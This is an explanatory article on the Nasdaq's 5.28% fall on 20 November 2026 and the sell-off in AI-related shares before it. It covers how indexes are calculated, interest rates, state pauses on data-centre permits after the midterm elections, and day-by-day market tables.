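# The Nasdaq's 5.28% fall on 20 November 2026 and its worst week since 2020

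## What do the Nasdaq Composite, a correction and a bear market measure?

On Friday 20 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 5.28% to 22,617.73. It was the index's second one-day fall of more than 5% in 15 days. The index lost 10.02% over the week, its worst weekly loss since 2020, which erased its gains for 2026. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, ended the same day more than 10% below its record.

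Much of the rise before the fall had come from AI shares, meaning shares of companies whose sales depend heavily on AI spending. These companies make chips, memory and network parts, rent out computing power, or develop AI. Investors still disagree about whether the Nasdaq fell more because these shares had become too expensive or because of interest rates, debt and politics.

### How an index works

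A share index condenses many share prices into one number. For the Nasdaq Composite ("the Nasdaq" from here on), Nasdaq, the company that runs the exchange, multiplies each share's price by the number of shares, adds up the results and divides the total by a scaling number, the divisor:

index = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …) ÷ D

Here p is a share's price, q is the number of shares and D is the divisor, which scales a total in the trillions of dollars down to a readable figure. A company's weight is its fraction of that total, and its effect on the index is its weight times its percentage price change. If a company makes up 10% of the index and its shares fall 14%, that fall alone lowers the index by 1.4%. The same fall in a company with a weight of 0.1% lowers the index by only 0.014%.

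In the week to 13 November, two companies' shares fell by similar percentages but had very different effects on the S&P 500, according to *Beneath the Index*, a newsletter that breaks down the index's moves by company (Der Stieg, 2026). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 12.75% and took 71.37 points off the index. The drugmaker Moderna fell 12.12% and took off 1.16 points. The S&P 500 still rose 2.51% that week because Broadcom, Apple and most other large companies gained.

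The Nasdaq Composite includes almost all ordinary shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange. Nasdaq (2025) sets no minimum size or trading volume and no limit on industry or country. A share must be listed only on Nasdaq and have traded there for at least one day. The index excludes funds, preferred shares and warrants. It held 3,374 securities on 30 June 2026, according to its factsheet (Nasdaq, 2026).

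The Nasdaq 100 is much narrower than the Composite. It holds 100 of the largest companies on the exchange, excludes financial firms, and limits the weight of its biggest members (Nasdaq, 2026). If one company exceeds 24% of the index, Nasdaq cuts its weight to 20% or less. If the companies that each weigh more than 4.5% together reach 48%, Nasdaq cuts their combined weight to 40%. After an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, a Nasdaq-listed company can enter the Composite after one day of trading. It can normally enter the Nasdaq 100 after 15 trading days at the earliest, and only if it ranks among the 40 largest members.

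The S&P 500 includes companies from other exchanges as well. US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026) counts 503 stocks from 500 companies in the index, since a few companies have more than one class of share. The index too weights by company value, but counts only the float, the shares that outside investors can readily trade. The Dow Jones Industrial Average has 30 members and uses an older method, weighting them by share price, so a $500 share counts five times as much as a $100 share, whatever the two companies are worth. Financial firms make up about 28% of the Dow and technology companies about 17%.

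These differences show clearly on a day when AI shares lead the losses. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported that on 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, the S&P 500 4.4% and the Dow 3.4%. Percentages are a safer guide than points. The Dow lost more points than the Nasdaq that day, 1,833 against 1,422, because it stood at about twice the level.

### Corrections and bear markets

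A correction is a close at least 10% below an index's most recent record close, and a bear market is a close at least 20% below it. These thresholds are conventions, and they apply whether the index takes two days or six months to fall that far. Despite its name, a correction does not imply that the earlier prices were wrong. An index that has lost 10% needs a gain of 11.1% to return to its record, and one that has lost 20% needs a gain of 25%.

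Some reports also count falls within the day, so they can label a decline differently from reports that use only closing values. During trading hours the exchange publishes a new value for the Nasdaq every second, so each day has a high, a low and a close. Suppose an index touches 10,200 and closes the same day at a record 10,000. Weeks later it drops to 7,950 at midday and recovers to close at 8,100. From close to close it has lost 19%, which is a correction. From the record close to the midday low it has lost 20.5%, and from the highest moment to the lowest, 22.1%. Reporters can therefore disagree about whether the index has entered a bear market even though their arithmetic is correct.

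Until 17:15 New York time, more than an hour after regular trading ends, Nasdaq can correct the last sale prices used to calculate the Composite's closing value. This is one reason why figures published within minutes of the close can differ slightly from the final ones.

### Volatility, yields and default insurance

The VIX is an index that uses option prices to estimate how much the S&P 500 will move, up or down, over the next 30 days. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, and it costs more when traders expect larger moves. The VIX is stated as an annual percentage. Dividing it by 16, roughly the square root of the number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move, so a VIX of 16 corresponds to about 1% a day and a VIX of 32 to about 2%.

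A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price. A bond that pays $50 a year yields 5% at a price of $1,000. If the price drops to $900, the same $50 is 5.6% of the price, before counting the gain when the borrower repays the full $1,000. Yields therefore rise when bond prices fall. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The yield on 10-year US government bonds, the usual benchmark for other borrowing, fell 6 basis points on 5 November, from 4.90% to 4.84%. AP reported that it had been above 5.30% in October.

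Yields affect share prices because investors discount future profits. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today. Raising the rate to 6% reduces that to about $56, or 9% less. The same increase reduces the value of $100 due in a year by less than 1%. Rising yields therefore hurt a company valued mainly for its profits in the 2030s more than one that earns its money now.

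A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default. At a price of 200 basis points, cover on $10 million of debt costs $200,000 a year. The price rises when investors think default is more likely, so it tracks the market's view of a company's debt.

Some funds add to the swings. A leveraged fund aims to return a multiple of the daily return of an index or a share. One ProShares fund, for example, targets twice the daily return of the S&P 500 before fees. To maintain its multiple, such a fund has to buy after the market rises and sell after it falls. With $100 of investors' money, a fund that targets double the return needs $200 of exposure to the index. A 5% fall costs it $10 and leaves $90 of money against $190 of exposure, so it must sell $10 of exposure to get back to double, whether or not its managers think shares have become cheap.

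### Who pays whom in the AI buildout

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the enormous computing power they need to train and run their models. They rent some from hyperscalers, the few very large companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, that build their own data centres. They rent some from neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Both pay chipmakers, chiefly Nvidia, and suppliers of memory, network parts and power equipment. Nucleus Wealth's *Still the most important stock in the universe* advises anyone who wants to understand Nvidia to start with its buyers: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and, to a lesser extent, Oracle.

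One company's spending is the next one's revenue, so a delay anywhere affects all of them. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion at 8% to fill a new data centre with chips, and the building gets its power connection six months late. The neocloud owes $40 million in interest for those months and collects no rent. The AI developer that had booked the space has less computing power to serve its own customers. The neocloud delays its next order, which pushes part of the expected sales of the chipmaker and the memory and network suppliers into a later year.

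A shortage of money has much the same effect. If a developer cannot raise funds, it signs up for less capacity. The neocloud's lenders then see its tenant as less able to pay and ask for a higher interest rate, and a project that is profitable at 8% may lose money at 10%. Hyperscalers are better protected because they have other large businesses to draw on, but they too depend on somebody renting or using what they build.

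Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, which pays for computing power that runs on chips. UBS's *AI outlook remains positive despite tech weakness* reported that the deal had heightened investors' concern about such arrangements, though the bank kept its favourable view of AI shares. Investors worry that a supplier's investment can come back to it as orders, making demand look stronger than it would if customers could spend only their own revenue and outsiders' money.

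Share price movements on 5 November were consistent with this chain. Investors feared that expensive borrowing and political opposition would slow the construction of data centres. According to AP, CoreWeave fell 9.8%, Nvidia 9.3%, the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) 17.3% and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, 7.5%. Good news spread in a similar way a week later, when an optimistic forecast from CoreWeave set off a rally. AMD and Broadcom each rose more than 18% that week, according to Der Stieg. Some of that gain was probably because Nvidia, a competitor of both companies, had just lost its chief executive.

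### How much of the indexes these companies make up

In October 2026, 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the S&P 500's value, according to Bianco's *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (2026). This broad list follows a classification by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan and consists of 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. The official technology sector, which excludes Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, made up 38.20% of the index in mid-November, according to Der Stieg. A similar group of 42 companies had accounted for two thirds of the S&P 500's rise since 2024, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Wall Street : 42 valeurs d’IA portent les deux tiers de la hausse* (2026).

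Bianco also compared the 49% with earlier manias in a Bank of America chart and found that only the nineteenth-century railroad boom was higher. This comparison needs some care because Bianco replaced the bank's current figure with one for the broad 41-company basket but left the earlier figures unchanged. The weight of the ten largest members is a simpler measure. It had reached almost 40% by mid-2025, a level last seen in the mid-1960s, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *In the Shadows of Giants*.

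The Nasdaq is even more concentrated. On 30 June 2026, its ten largest securities made up 53% of its value, and technology companies made up 63.51%. Health care had 902 securities, almost twice technology's 482, but made up only 5.06% of the index's value.

Nvidia was the heaviest member of the Nasdaq that day, at 10.59%. Its weight in the S&P 500 was smaller and shrank during November as its share price fell. Der Stieg's figures imply a weight of about 7.6% on 6 November, because Nvidia's 12.75% fall over the following week lowered the index by 71.37 points, or 0.97%, and 0.97 divided by 12.75 is 0.076. By 13 November the weight had dropped to roughly 6.5%. That estimate fits the holdings in ProShares' *S&P 500 Ex-Health Care ETF* (2026), which had 6.74% of its money in Nvidia that day. The fund leaves out health care, so its other weights are slightly higher than those of the full index.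 By then Apple was the largest company in the S&P 500, and Nvidia, worth $3.9 trillion, was the second largest.

An index need not fall as far as one of its most heavily weighted shares. Ro (2026), in *Glad I've been diversified*, pointed out that by mid-November Nvidia had fallen 31.9% from its high of 6 October and the S&P 500 only 3.3%. Nvidia's latest losses had followed the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a problem that its competitors did not share. By contrast, doubts about whether data centres will be built on time, or whether anyone will lend the money for them, affect most of the 41 companies at once. On 5 November, Nvidia's own fall accounted for only about one percentage point of the Nasdaq's 5.5% fall, and other shares for the rest, if Nvidia's weight was still near the June figure.

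## How did AI shares go from a record on 6 October to a 5.5% fall on 5 November?

On 6 October 2026 the Nasdaq closed at 27,599.79, its second record in two days, and the S&P 500 closed above 7,800 for the first time. By 5 November the Nasdaq had fallen 11.9%. About two thirds of the fall came before the results of the 3 November midterm elections, though most commentators on 5 November blamed the elections.

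### What had lifted AI shares

Chipmakers were still forecasting rapid growth in early October. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that demand for computing power exceeded supply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), and the company planned to supply many more chips in 2027. Marvell, which designs chips for data centres, raised its revenue forecast for 2028, and its shares rose 5.8% on 6 October. The power company Constellation Energy rose 12.3% after signing a 3,590-megawatt supply deal with Alphabet. The rally also rested partly on profits that companies were already making. Analysts expected technology companies' third-quarter profits to be 66.5% higher than a year earlier, compared with 30.6% for the S&P 500 as a whole, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

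The rally was also narrow. Randall (2026), in *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*, put the combined value of the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Tesla) at a record of roughly $25 trillion. Yet fewer than half of the S&P 500's members closed above their average price over the previous 200 trading days, and that proportion had been shrinking since August. On the Nasdaq exchange, 2,394 shares rose on the day of the record and 2,378 fell, while 61 reached their highest price in a year and 182 reached their lowest.

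High interest rates contributed to the fall. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had raised rates in September for the first time since 2023, and long-term bond yields were near their highest level in two decades. Investors preferred Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta because these companies had relatively little debt and earned plenty of cash. But all four were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, and their debts were growing. Randall reported that, in the week of the record, Singapore's state investment company, Temasek, called a reversal in AI shares the biggest risk to global markets.

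### The doubts of October

Starting in mid-October, the Nasdaq fell more than 500 points in a day, about 2% at the time, four times before 5 November. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traced the weakness to two worries that predated the election.

One question was whether spending on AI would earn an adequate return. A company that spends $100 billion on chips with a useful life of five years needs to earn about $20 billion a year from them, after running costs, just to break even. Investors had readily accepted such spending while sales were growing quickly, but they became less patient as the amounts rose.

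The other worry was neocloud debt. Borrowing had become more expensive since late summer, and the shares of CoreWeave and Nebius lost at least half their value between 6 October and 5 November. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November. Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data-centre projects by Nebius and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale.

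On 2 November the Nasdaq 100 closed in a correction. The broader Nasdaq Composite ended election day, 3 November, at 25,372.01, already 8.1% below its record. Some of that decline may have reflected worry about the vote, since candidates of both parties were campaigning for limits on data centres. It can hardly have reflected the result in Texas, the industry's most important state, because few people had expected a close race for governor there.

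### The fall of 5 November

Most US shares rose on the morning of Thursday 5 November but quickly lost their gains. The Nasdaq fell 1,421.52 points, or 5.52%, to close at 24,315.00. It was the index's largest percentage fall since April 2025, when President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs drove down markets worldwide. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% to 7,353.73, and all 11 of its sectors fell.

Chip shares fell furthest. The Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks large chip companies, lost 12%. Nvidia fell 9.3%, its worst fall since 27 January 2025, when the success of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had raised doubts about how many chips AI needs. AMD fell 17.3%. The memory makers Micron and Sandisk fell 17.5% and 22.3%, after their share prices had tripled and quadrupled in 2026, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points in Tech Rout*. The Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%, or about $2.5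 trillion in market value, and the VIX rose to its highest level since March.

The selling spread to Asian markets, where chipmakers are also prominent. South Korea's Kospi index fell 5.3% and Japan's Nikkei 225 fell 1.8%, AP reported.

Qualcomm, which mainly makes chips for phones, fell 9.5% after forecasting slightly lower profits than analysts expected. AppLovin, which uses AI to place advertisements in mobile apps, rose 31% after reporting a 76% increase in quarterly earnings per share. Investors were evidently still willing to buy a company that makes money from using AI, even as they sold companies that equip data centres.

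### How an election could reduce chip orders

On 5 November, investors and analysts linked the fall to the elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Democrats also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, according to *白宫欲推“本土化”，地方选举却亮红灯* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. The states where they took governorships from Republicans hold 37% of America's planned data-centre capacity, according to *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem, 2026). Voters also backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots. Many blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and others objected to their noise and water use.

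Governors matter more than Congress here because state agencies issue many of the permits a data centre needs. For example, developers who build their own gas power plants to avoid a long wait for a grid connection need an air permit, often from an office the governor controls. If a state stops issuing a permit, projects that still need it have to wait. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) lists other powers of governors and legislatures, such as ending tax breaks and appointing new utility regulators.

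When a data centre opens late, its operator needs chips later than planned. Scott Chronert of Citi Research, quoted in The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026), said that a slower buildout would change the "fundamental trajectory" of many suppliers. A pause would also add to October's worries about debt, because neoclouds would wait longer to collect rent.

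The bank UBS estimated that around 30% of the data-centre capacity that the US expects to add in 2028 could be at risk. The Straits Times gave the basis only as "potential construction pauses", and did not report which states UBS had counted or how long it expected the pauses to last. The estimate is plausible as a measure of exposure. Two days before the vote, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, had forecast that the US would add 62.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2028, close to 30% of it in Texas. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) They calculated that if a supporter of a pause won in every state where one was running, about 30 GW, nearly half of the total, would be in states led by such supporters.

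In a calmer note on 2 November, before the election, UBS did not expect a change in control of Congress to derail the expansion of data centres, according to EconoTimes' *UBS Says Midterms Could Complicate Fiscal Negotiations* (2026). On 4 November, UBS strategist Keith Parker warned that the largest effect on shares would probably come from state regulation of data centres. His warning is compatible with the earlier note, which was about Congress.

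### Does the election explain the fall?

Investors knew the main election results before trading began on 4 November. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% that day, its best in three months, and the Nasdaq rose 1.4%. Investors welcomed the end of uncertainty about the election, and oil prices fell on hopes that the new Congress would hasten the end of the war with Iran. Any harm the Democratic victory did to the market as a whole did not show in share prices until the next day.

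Data-centre shares fell immediately. On 4 November, Hut 8 lost 23%, IREN 11% and Core Scientific 10%. The hyperscalers rose because investors expected slower construction to reduce the companies' spending and weaken their smaller competitors. The table shows share moves on 4 November, from The Straits Times and Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*, and on the following day.

| Share or index | 4 November | 5 November | Both days |
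|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CoreWeave | −9.9% | −9.8% | −18.7% |
| AMD | +1.0% | −17.3% | −16.5% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −3.1% | −12% | about −15% |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | −9.3% | −12.2% |
| Meta | +1.4% | −4.0% | −2.7% |
| Alphabet | +3.2% | −2.2% | +0.9% |
| Microsoft | +6.7% | −3.6% | +2.9% |
| Amazon | +6.1% | −2.2% | +3.8% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | −2.8% |
| Nasdaq | +1.4% | −5.5% | −4.2% |

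Over the two days, shares in companies that sell or rent out chips fell between 12% and 19%, while shares in three of the four hyperscalers rose. This fits the election explanation well, because a pause in construction would reduce sales at Nvidia and AMD but let Microsoft and Amazon keep more of their cash for a while. AMD had raised its growth forecast for 2027 just before the fall, so weak results cannot explain the drop in its shares.

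The vote alone does not explain why the selling became so much heavier on the second day. Investors may have needed time to work out what the new governors could do. Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading said that the governorships had made a data-centre slowdown the lasting theme of the election. Falling prices may also have led more people to sell. Jay Hatfield of Infrastructure Capital Advisors called the selling "a true panic" (Almazora, 2026, *Nasdaq enters correction as AI stocks sink after midterm elections*).

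David Bahnsen, an investment manager, instead blamed high share prices. He told Kiplinger that technology shares had become "completely disconnected from reality" and were still too expensive after the fall. Kiplinger also said investors were taking profits on the year's biggest gainers. The heavy losses of Micron and Sandisk fit this account, but also the election explanation, because both companies sell memory to data centres. Profit-taking does not explain why CoreWeave and Nebius fell by 10% and 15% on 5 November. Their shares had already roughly halved in a month, so recent buyers had few profits to take. Doubts about their debts and the prospect of delays better explain those falls.

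### Which restrictions were in force

The largest state restrictions began before the election, and a Republican governor, Greg Abbott of Texas, imposed the most important one. He started an audit of data centres' requests for grid connections on 3 August, and on 21 September the state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits for data centres. Oregon had halted projects on state land, and on 9 October it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until 1 July 2027. 高 also mentions a pause in New York.

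Local governments had gone further, with little effect. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects totaling 2.3 GW, compared with 38 GW due to open in 2027. In a separate count, Barkin and colleagues found that most projects in restricted areas were already legally protected or would not need the blocked approval until after the pause ended.

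The new restrictions that investors feared on 5 November were still campaign promises, and the winning candidates would not take office until January:

- In Texas, the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wanted a moratorium on new data centres until the legislature passed laws to protect residents. Republicans kept a 19–12 majority in the state Senate, so ending the moratorium would require a deal between the parties. Projects already under construction would reportedly be exempt, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026).
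- In Ohio, Amy Acton supported a moratorium until data centres met certain conditions, such as using union labour and paying all their utility costs. She had not said whether she would impose it by executive order, and Republicans controlled both chambers of the legislature.
- In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms wanted a pause on all new construction. Democrats also won a 3–2 majority on the commission that sets the terms on which the state's main power company serves data centres.
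- In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium. The president can veto such a law, and Trump wanted companies to build their data centres in the US.

The Nasdaq set its October record 15 days after Texas froze permits, so the freeze alone had not frightened investors. The election gave them reason to expect a longer one. Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues thought Abbott might reopen permitting around December. They estimated that under Hinojosa, approvals could stay on hold until the legislative session ended on 31 May 2027, or until new rules took effect late that summer, which would add five to nine months to the pause.

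Such a delay would mostly affect 2028, because roughly three quarters of the 33.8 GW due to open in the 20 largest state markets in 2027 was already under construction. Even for 2028, many candidates wanted to attach conditions to new projects, such as paying for grid upgrades, rather than block them. Developers can usually meet such conditions, though doing so raises their costs.

### How much capacity a pause would delay

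Estimates of the capacity at risk varied because analysts measured different things. Thomas counted 158.6 GW, or 41% of all planned US capacity, in nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reported 191 GW from the energy analysts Orennia, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The insurer Allianz Trade put about a third of planned additions at risk in the same three states. These figures describe how much developers hope to build in places where a pause is possible, and much of it may never open regardless of who is governor.

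Forecasts of actual delays were far smaller. Morgan Stanley expected about 5 GW to open in 2029 instead of 2028 and thought the fall in AI shares had gone too far, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). Texas then lifted its permit pause on 17 November, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Rystad estimated that a new pause under Hinojosa, lasting until September 2027, would delay about 3 GW. It expected the US to add 121 GW between 2027 and 2030, out of 300 GW that developers had announced.

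The semiconductor index fell 12% in a day, but a delay of this size would justify only a small fall in share prices. Five gigawatts is about 8% of the 62.2 GW that Barkin and colleagues expected for 2028. At a discount rate of 10% a year, sales that arrive a year late are worth about 9% less today. The delay would therefore reduce the present value of chip sales to US data centres opening in 2028 by about 0.7%.

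This calculation leaves out the most serious danger, that a delay becomes a cancellation. A neocloud that cannot pay its interest while it waits for a permit may never order the chips. If the full 30% in UBS's estimate were lost rather than delayed, chipmakers would suffer much more. Investors who sold on 5 November must have feared something worse than a one-year delay, or had other reasons to sell, such as high valuations and the cost of borrowing. The evidence from October suggests that both were true of many investors.

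### The partial recovery to 13 November

The Nasdaq recovered to 25,136.27 by Friday 13 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). It was 3.4% above its 5 November close and had regained 58% of the points lost that day. CoreWeave's optimistic forecast had helped bring buyers back. The index was less than 1% below its level on election day, and the S&P 500, at 7,561.67, was almost unchanged from before the results.

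After October's losses, the Nasdaq was still 8.9% below its record on Friday 13 November. It fell 0.9% that day, a day after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. AMD lost 8.8% and Broadcom 4.8%. Investors were waiting for Nvidia's quarterly results on Tuesday 17 November and Anthropic's IPO later that week, which Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday But Ends the Week Up* predicted would keep markets volatile.

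## What happened from 16 to 20 November?

The Nasdaq fell on four of the week's five days and lost 2,518.54 points, or 10.02%. It lost 1,261.47 of those points, almost exactly half, on Friday. By Thursday evening it had lost 5.0%, about as much as the S&P 500 and less than the Dow, which had lost 6.2% even though it contains far fewer technology companies.

| Close | Nasdaq | Change | S&P 500 | Change | Dow | Change |
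|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fri 13 Nov | 25,136.27 | | 7,561.67 | | 52,347.55 | |
| Mon 16 Nov | 24,509.75 | −2.49% | 7,416.59 | −1.92% | 51,608.17 | −1.41% |
| Tue 17 Nov | 24,328.38 | −0.74% | 7,340.53 | −1.03% | 50,759.42 | −1.64% |
| Wed 18 Nov | 24,429.89 | +0.42% | 7,323.63 | −0.23% | 50,198.17 | −1.11% |
| Thu 19 Nov | 23,879.20 | −2.25% | 7,175.83 | −2.02% | 49,097.06 | −2.19% |
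| Fri 20 Nov | 22,617.73 | −5.28% | 6,910.39 | −3.70% | 48,147.33 | −1.93% |
| Week | | −10.02% | | −8.61% | | −8.02% |

Tuesday's closes come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), Thursday's from ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) and Friday's from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Adding the reported point losses back to these figures gives the other closes.

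The figure of 24,556.89 sometimes given as Monday's Nasdaq close is an intraday level. It comes from a version of Reuters' *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026) last updated at 3:04 p.m. New York time, almost an hour before trading ended. The index lost another 47 points by the close.

### Monday to Thursday

AI shares led Monday's losses. Investors were still reacting to Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive, which had prompted the US government to restrict China's access to the best AI chips. By mid-afternoon the Philadelphia semiconductor index was down 4.6%, Nvidia 4.2%, CoreWeave 6.2% and Nebius 7.5%, Reuters reported. On the Nasdaq exchange 3,613 shares had fallen and 1,129 had risen. The Nasdaq index closed 11.2% below its October record, which put it back in a correction. It had first closed in a correction on 5 November,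 then rallied out of it the following week.

Shares in many large companies outside technology were still doing well. Twenty-one members of the S&P 500 reached their highest price in a year on Monday, and only six reached their lowest. Ross Mayfield, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told Reuters that investors were "probing other corners of the equity market" rather than panicking or abandoning shares altogether.

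On Tuesday those other parts of the market fell too. AI shares held steadier that morning, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia and other AI stocks hold steadier following their latest sell-off* (2026). Nvidia closed down only 0.44%, and Broadcom closed up 2.46%. All 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell, with financial companies (−1.87%) and utilities (−1.6%) falling most. The software companies Salesforce and ServiceNow lost 9.45% and 6.51%, and Nike, IBM and UnitedHealth lost more than 4% each. Home Depot fell after a disappointing forecast, and an index of American homebuilders' confidence dropped to its lowest level since 2012 the same day. The Dow fell more than twice as much as the Nasdaq, which fits poorly with Xinhua's description of the day as a deepening of the AI sell-off.

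Nvidia published its quarterly results after Tuesday's close. The Nasdaq rose 0.42% on Wednesday, its only gain of the week, although Nvidia's shares fell again. The Dow lost another 1.11%. That day the Federal Reserve published minutes showing that almost all its officials thought another interest rate rise would probably be appropriate in December.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday and closed at $97.17, 17% above their offer price of $83. But more than 90% of the S&P 500's members fell, ABC News reported, and the Dow lost 1,101 points, its largest loss of the week. The S&P 500 was now 8.2% below its record, while the Nasdaq was still up 2.7% for the year.

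The semiconductor index lost about 7% over these four days, against 5% for the Nasdaq. But doubts about AI cannot explain all of the broad losses on Tuesday and Thursday, because higher interest rates and weak housing would hurt banks, utilities and home-improvement shops whether or not companies build more data centres.

### Friday by the clock

Asian markets fell first on Friday 20 November. Taiwan's main index closed 5.65% lower, and Japan's Nikkei 225 and South Korea's Kospi each lost about 5%. All three markets had closed by 2 a.m. New York time, more than seven hours before New York opened, so their investors were reacting to Thursday's losses and overnight news. European indexes then fell sharply too, according to Associated Press' *U.S. stocks tumble, and the S&P 500 drops* (2026).

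Shares outside technology held up through the New York morning. At 12:59 p.m. the technology analyst Luke Lango wrote that the Dow and the equal-weight version of the S&P 500 were both higher on the day (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*). An equal-weight index counts each company the same, so when it rises while the ordinary S&P 500 falls, the losses are concentrated in the biggest companies.

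But by 1:44 p.m. the Dow was down 329 points, and it lost another 621 before the close. The table compares the Associated Press's early-afternoon figures with those at the close.

| | Early afternoon | Close |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dow | −0.7% | −1.93% |
| S&P 500 | −2.2% | −3.70% |
| Nasdaq | −3.6% | −5.28% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −8.3% | −10.73% |
| AMD | −10.9% | −13.25% |
| Broadcom | −11.5% | −12.19% |

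By 1:44 p.m. the Nasdaq had fallen about five times as much as the Dow in percentage terms. From then until the close the indexes fell by similar amounts, with the Nasdaq losing a further 1.7%, the S&P 500 1.5% and the Dow 1.3%. Chipmakers had already taken most of their losses by early afternoon, and in the last two hours investors sold stocks across nearly the whole market.

The cause of the afternoon selling is less clear. During the session Anna Paulson, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, said she was willing to consider raising rates at consecutive meetings, according to *美股收盘* (2026), a closing report from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press. The S&P 500's decline from its record was also passing 10%, which some investors may have treated as a reason to sell.

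At the close, both the S&P 500 and the Dow were in a correction. It was the S&P 500's first since March 2025, according to *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (Troise and Veiga, 2026). The Nasdaq 100 lost 5.61% and entered a bear market. The broader Nasdaq Composite closed 18.1% below its record, and a further fall of 2.4% would have put it in a bear market too. The Composite began the day up 2.7% for the year and ended it down 2.7%, while the S&P 500 was still up 0.9% for the year and the Dow 0.2%.

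The VIX reached 40.03 during Friday's trading and closed at 35.89, up 26.2% from about 28 on Thursday. Option prices implied typical daily moves in the S&P 500 of 1.8% at Thursday's close, 2.2% at Friday's close and 2.5% at Friday's high. Even at that high, option traders were pricing in considerably calmer days than Friday.

### Which shares fell most

Technology fell 7.11%, the most of any S&P 500 sector. Consumer discretionary companies, which sell things people can put off buying, had the next-largest fall, at 3.50%. Amazon and Tesla, both in that sector, fell 4.1% and 7.64%. Consumer staples was the only sector to rise, gaining 0.68%. Walmart rose 1.52%, PepsiCo 1.11% and Coca-Cola 0.94%. Outside that sector, UnitedHealth and the big telephone companies also rose. Investors who wanted to stay in shares were choosing companies whose customers buy about as much in bad years as in good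 ones.

All 30 members of the semiconductor index fell, and the index lost 17.13% over the week. Arm, which designs processors, lost 14.09% on Friday, and Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and many others, lost 9.48%. Among sellers of other data-centre equipment, Lumentum, which makes optical parts that carry data between chips, fell 13.94%, the disk-drive maker Seagate 12.35% and the server maker Dell 11.04%. Hut 8, which had lost 23% the day after the elections, lost another 17.65%. Anthropic fell 8.5% to $88.91 on its second day of trading and at one point traded at $83.05, five cents above its offer price.

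Comparing the day with 5 November, when the Nasdaq fell by almost the same percentage, brings out what was different.

| Share or index | 5 November | 20 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nasdaq | −5.52% | −5.28% |
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | −3.70% |
| Dow | −3.4% | −1.93% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −12% | −10.73% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | −14.01% |
| AMD | −17.3% | −13.25% |
| Micron | −17.5% | −13.89% |
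| Sandisk | −22.3% | −16.05% |
| CoreWeave | −9.8% | −12.02% |
| Meta | −4.0% | −5.93% |
| Amazon | −2.2% | −4.1% |
| Microsoft | −3.6% | −2.77% |
| Alphabet | −2.2% | −2.59% |

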